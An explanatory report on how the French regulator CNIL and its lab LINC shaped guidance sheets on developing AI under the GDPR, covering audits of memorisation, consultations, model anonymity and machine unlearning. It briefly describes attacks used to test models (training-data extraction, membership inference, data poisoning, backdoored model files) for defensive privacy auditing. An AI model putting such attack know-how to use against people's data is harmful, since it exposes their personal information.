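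The CNIL does not name the department behind the study. The study's design suggests it was LINC, which has a sociologist whose job includes building links with researchers. The CNIL's tenth-anniversary timeline for LINC lists AI explainability, but it also lists work on elections and automated decisions that other departments wrote. LINC probably had a large part in the study, but it is unknown whether LINC worked for the AI department or alongside it.

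### Tracing the descent of open models

In June 2025 LINC's site presented a project on the genealogy of open-source AI models, those that anyone can download and adapt. The tool covers models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosted about two million of them by September 2025. The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, the notice that accompanies the tool, describes four ways of deriving one model from another:

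- **Fine-tuning:** training it further on specialised data.
- **Quantisation:** storing its numbers less precisely.
- **Adaptation:** adjusting it with a method that needs little computing power.
- **Merging:** combining parts of several models.

A model's descent matters for privacy because a model can memorise personal data. Suppose a model has memorised someone's phone number and other developers have made 50 new models from it. Some of those may still contain the number even if the original developer removes it. To ask for its removal, the person would need to know which models contain it, and a family tree would at least show which ones to check. It would not show whose data went into the first model, since developers of open models do not always disclose what they trained on. The CNIL says it wants to study how people's rights could apply in such cases.

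The CNIL cites the classification of attacks in Vallet's 2022 dossier to show that attackers can extract training data. Research on LINC's site clearly fed a later CNIL project here, but the research was Vallet's own. The notice does not name the department that built the tool, and publication on LINC's site does not show which one did, because the AI department often publishes there.

### PANAME

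PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is a project to build software for testing whether a model processes personal data. The CNIL announced it with three partners: ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency; PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital platforms; and iPoP, an interdisciplinary research programme on privacy. The tests have legal consequences because the EDPB concluded in December 2024 that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, since they can memorise it. Developers therefore need a way to find out whether a particular model has memorised such data.

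PANAME resembles the audit tool in the 2023 plan. The CNIL intended to use that tool to examine systems submitted to it, but it offers PANAME to developers and users so that they can check models themselves. PANAME therefore supplements the how-to sheets as much as it serves inspectors.

The CNIL does not say which of its departments runs PANAME. The project returns to the attacks Vallet described in 2022, and his department's work includes auditing AI, so the AI department is more likely than LINC to lead it. LINC could well have contributed, since Pialat works on both AI and re-identification, but in its announcement the CNIL mentions the lab only as where the explainability findings will appear.

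## The guidance sheets and their use of LINC's work

The CNIL cites LINC articles in at least four of its how-to sheets, always to explain a technical point. Most of these references are to work by Vallet or Léautier, who both later worked in the AI department. The CNIL took the legal rules in the sheets from the GDPR, EU case law and the EDPB, and it changed many details after two public consultations.

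### From first drafts to final sheets

On 11 October 2023, less than nine months after announcing the work, the CNIL published its first eight drafts, which covered building training datasets. The CNIL's *Public consultation* (2024) summarises the 43 responses it had received by 15 December. The final versions came out in French on 8 April 2024. The English translations are dated June and July 2024, which can make the first recommendations look later than they were.

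A second consultation, from 10 June to 1 October 2024, covered seven more drafts and a questionnaire on when an AI model itself contains personal data. The CNIL published the final versions of the sheets on informing people and respecting their rights in February 2025. Two more, on legitimate interest and web scraping, followed on 19 June, according to Hogan Lovells' *Processing personal data while developing an AI system*. The last three, on annotation, security and the status of models, appeared on 22 July. The CNIL held back a draft on releasing models as open source and plans a separate sheet on that subject.

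The July 2025 sheets appear to be the latest sheets on AI development. The CNIL had promised recommendations for the second half of that year on how responsibility is divided among the companies that design, adapt and integrate a model. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* shows that part of this work, on models that contain personal data, was still planned for 2026. The CNIL's English list of AI publications from late May to early December 2026 includes no new development sheet.

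The CNIL's newer texts deal mainly with how people use AI. In a July 2026 note with CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, the CNIL (2026) examines AI agents, whose memory of a user can grow into a detailed profile. *IA en contexte de soins*, a guide the CNIL produced with the health authority HAS, is for health professionals and organisations that use AI.

### What the sheets ask of developers

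The sheets cover the development phase, from designing a system to training its model. Some contributors doubted that this phase can be separated from deployment, since many companies adapt an existing model for immediate use. The CNIL kept the distinction because the two phases can involve different organisations and different people's data, but it said that adapting a model counts as development.

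Several contributors also asked what legal force the sheets had. The CNIL replied that its recommendations are not binding, and it revised the text to distinguish them from legal obligations and from good practices that go further than the law. A developer can depart from a recommendation but must be able to justify the choice.

The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), an overview of the sheets, begins with the requirement that developers must decide what a system is for before they collect personal data. "The development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad a purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can state the type of system and what it could technically do.

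Developers also need a legal basis. Companies often have no practical way to ask for consent from people whose data they find online, so many rely on legitimate interest. This requires a lawful and specific interest, a real need for the data, and safeguards that keep the effect on people's privacy proportionate. Companies may scrape websites on this basis, but not sites that use technical barriers to block scrapers.

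The principle of minimisation limits developers to the personal data they need. The CNIL's sheet on system design, *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024), requires developers to prefer a method that achieves the same result with less personal data and to justify using deep learning. Very large datasets remain lawful if the developer has thought about what to include.

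People have rights over the training data, and over the model unless it is anonymous. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains how to respond to their requests. Security measures must match the risk. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) explains how developers can check whether someone could extract personal data from a model, in which case the GDPR applies to the model.

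### References to LINC

| Sheet | LINC work | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 6, system design | Article on federated learning | Training on datasets that stay with their holders |
| 10, people's rights | Article on machine unlearning | The principle, advantages and limits of unlearning |
| 10, people's rights | "Small taxonomy of attacks on AI systems" | Attacks that can test what a model has learned about a person |
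| 12, security | "Les gestes qui sauvent" | Checking training data for tampering |
| 12, security | Two-part article on synthetic data | Replacing real data where a task does not need it |
| 12, security | The whole series on AI security | Further reading |
| 13, status of models | "Small taxonomy of attacks on AI systems" | Attacks that can extract training data |

Four of the seven references lead to Vallet's 2022 security dossier, which includes the taxonomy and the "gestes qui sauvent" (roughly, "life-saving steps"). A fifth leads to Léautier's article on synthetic data. The other two lead to articles on federated learning and machine unlearning, which have no known author. None of the seven can be traced to a member of LINC's own team.

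The references also carry little legal weight. In each case, the CNIL sends readers to LINC for an explanation of a technique or an attack, while the obligation comes from the GDPR. A developer could comply with all four sheets without reading any LINC articles, though some passages would be harder to understand.

Three other sheets don't mention LINC's work. The CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) refers to poisoning, federated learning and machine unlearning without mentioning the lab. The technical references in the CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) are to academic papers and software tools, including work by Sorscher and colleagues on removing unhelpful training data. The CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) relies on the GDPR, a court judgment and the EDPB.

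These counts exclude the introductory sheet, sheets 1 to 4, the two on legitimate interest and scraping, and the one on annotation. Most of those cover legal questions that LINC's technical articles do not. In the seven sheets counted, the CNIL names none of LINC's foresight reports and does not mention the 2023 dossier on generative AI.

### The security sheet beside the 2022 dossier

The security sheet has the most references to LINC, so it is the best sheet for checking whether LINC's research shaped the guidance. Several of its measures match advice in Vallet's dossier, but most of these could have come from other sources.

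| Measure in the security sheet | In the 2022 dossier | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Judging risks by severity and likelihood | Yes | The CNIL's general method for impact assessments |
| Fixing ordinary software weaknesses | Yes | The CNIL's general security guide |
| Checking training data for tampering | Yes, and the CNIL cites it | Security agencies' guides |
| Adding noise through differential privacy | Yes | Academic research |
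| Giving users confidence scores | Advises hiding or simplifying them | The need for users to spot errors |
| Using safe file formats | New | A study by the security firm Trail of Bits |
| Listing software components | New | The second consultation |
| Watermarking generated content | New | LINC's 2023 article on watermarks, or guidance from ANSSI |

The measure against tampering has the clearest link to LINC. The CNIL suggests active learning, in which the system picks out examples for a person to review, and says that LINC's article describes it. For the other matching measures, the only evidence of a link is that the advice in the two texts is similar.

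Both texts warn that an attacker may find it easier to break into ordinary software than to attack the model, but any security engineer might give the same warning, and the CNIL's advice on conventional security covers the same subject.

The dossier and the security sheet also share sources, so they would resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other. Vallet used MITRE's ATLAS database in 2022, and the CNIL lists it among the 14 resources at the end of the sheet. The list also includes LINC's series and material from ANSSI and the British, German, American and EU cybersecurity bodies. If the AI department did copy from the dossier, it was re-using work by its own head.

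Vallet had warned that confidence scores help attackers. The CNIL repeats the warning in the security sheet but also recommends the scores to help users recognise mistakes, as long as the developer considers how an attacker might exploit them. The CNIL had to balance secrecy against people's ability to question a system's output, which was less of a concern in a dossier about attacks.

The CNIL's advice on file formats reflects newer practice. Some formats for saving a model, such as pickle, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The CNIL recommends alternatives such as safetensors, which store the model's numbers without executable code. It also cites the Trail of Bits study on models from collaborative platforms, since these models can contain corrupted files or backdoors. That study is a more likely source for this advice than LINC.

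The security sheet also omits two of Vallet's suggested protections, pruning and quantisation, which are ways of shrinking a model. One respondent to the CNIL's questionnaire said that evidence for the effect of pruning on memorisation was still lacking, but the CNIL does not explain the omission.

### What the consultations changed

Businesses, their trade bodies and their advisers sent 29 of the 43 responses to the first consultation and 43 of the 62 to the second. Civil society associations sent one response to the first and three to the second. The drafts therefore got much more scrutiny from organisations that have to follow the guidance than from groups representing the people whose data those organisations use.

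The CNIL credits contributors to the second consultation with several additions to the security sheet, including an inventory of software components, plans for responding to an incident and returning to an earlier version, and secure hardware for running sensitive code. Contributors also proposed homomorphic encryption, which Vallet had covered in 2022. The CNIL declined to recommend it for general use because it is impractical in many cases, but kept it as an option to explore.

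Contributors also won changes to the legal advice. In the draft on informing people, the CNIL had expected developers to give the domain names and web addresses of the pages they scraped. Many contributors objected that this could expose trade secrets or help attackers extract data from the model. The CNIL made giving these details a good practice instead. Developers who use a large number of sources can generally describe the categories of sources and name a few main examples.

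Some contributors wanted developers who rely on legitimate interest to consider only the risks of the development phase. The CNIL refused, because an unrepresentative dataset can lead to discrimination once people start using the system, but it agreed that developers cannot foresee every risk of deployment.

The questionnaire on AI models was the most technical part of the second consultation, but 16 of its 27 responses came from people in legal roles. Six came from executives, five from people in technical AI roles and none from technical specialists in information security. Respondents still identified duplicate records, unusual records and overfitting (learning the training data too closely) as causes of memorisation, and the CNIL later included all three in the sheet on the status of models. These causes are well known in the research, so the consultation may only have confirmed what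 the CNIL's engineers already knew.

### Case law and the EDPB's opinion on AI models

For legal points that a technical article could not settle, the sheets draw on judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The CNIL relies on a judgment of May 2023 to say that people may be entitled to extracts from a training dataset if they need them to exercise their other rights. After the first consultation, it added conditions from a judgment of July 2023 on when a company can use sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". This part of the work probably came from the CNIL's lawyers, to whom the AI department also answers, although the sheets do not show who drafted which passage.

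The EDPB had more influence on the status of models. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* dates its Opinion 28/2024 to 17 December 2024, between the close of the second consultation and publication of the CNIL's sheet on the subject. As the CNIL summarises the opinion, a model designed to produce information about people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

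- that someone could identify those people from the model's parameters
- that someone could extract their personal data by querying the model

Data protection authorities have to assess this case by case. The opinion lists ways to demonstrate that a model is anonymous, and the CNIL states that it based its own method on that list. This is a much more direct acknowledgement than anything it says about LINC. However, the CNIL is a member of the EDPB, so its staff may have contributed some of the ideas in the opinion.

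The CNIL's method starts with warning signs, such as names in the training data, duplicate records or a model with many parameters for the amount of data. In one of its examples, a developer trains a neural network to recognise household appliances from energy use. If only a few homes have a particular appliance, the model may produce noticeably higher confidence scores for the homes in its training data. An attacker could use this difference to work out which households took part. The CNIL concludes that the developer needs to test the model with attacks.

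The developer starts with easy attacks and moves on to harder ones. In another example, a hospital removes direct identifiers from medical reports and uses the reports to adapt a language model. Simple queries extract personal data from the public texts used in earlier training, but no medical data. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical data as equally exposed, or keep testing to find out how easily it can be extracted.

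LINC's taxonomy describes the attacks, and the law determines the consequences of a successful one. The developer has to consider the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to extract personal data, including their cost, the time required and the available technology. If the chance of extracting the data by such means is insignificant, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

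### When a developer must retrain a model

To explain why it is technically difficult for a developer to meet someone's request to erase their data from a trained model, the CNIL refers readers to LINC's article on machine unlearning and to a document by experts working for the EDPB. It also points to attacks in LINC's taxonomy as a way to test whether the model has learned something about the person.

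According to the research, the developer's two main options are retraining the model, which is expensive, and using filters, which leave the data in the model. The research does not settle whether the developer is allowed to refuse to retrain.

Contributors to the second consultation disagreed on whether retraining was disproportionate. Some thought it always was, at least for general-purpose models, while others would accept it at regular intervals, such as every six months. One contributor argued that the GDPR does not explicitly allow refusal on grounds of disproportionate cost. Another proposed weighing the cost, the number of requests, the effect on performance and the consequences for the person.

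The CNIL chose a test that weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the developer's freedom to conduct a business, which depends partly on the cost of retraining. Developers who still have the training data should retrain by default, but they can do so periodically and handle several requests at once. The GDPR normally gives them one month to respond, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. They can use filters until the next version is ready, or instead of retraining if retraining would be disproportionate.

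In two of the CNIL's examples, a model has retained personal data, but the legal reasoning leads to different outcomes. In the first, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that gives accurate information about their official role. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a person discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, because the information is private and financial, which strengthens the case for erasure.

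The technical research affects the choice of filter more directly. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected, because a blacklist can change the pattern of a model's answers enough for an attacker to identify the people on it through membership inference. The CNIL does not cite LINC for this point. Vallet had already raised the idea of filtering outputs in his June 2023 slides, before either consultation.

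The CNIL warns that if methods for unlearning or for identifying people in models improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today, even without a change in the law.
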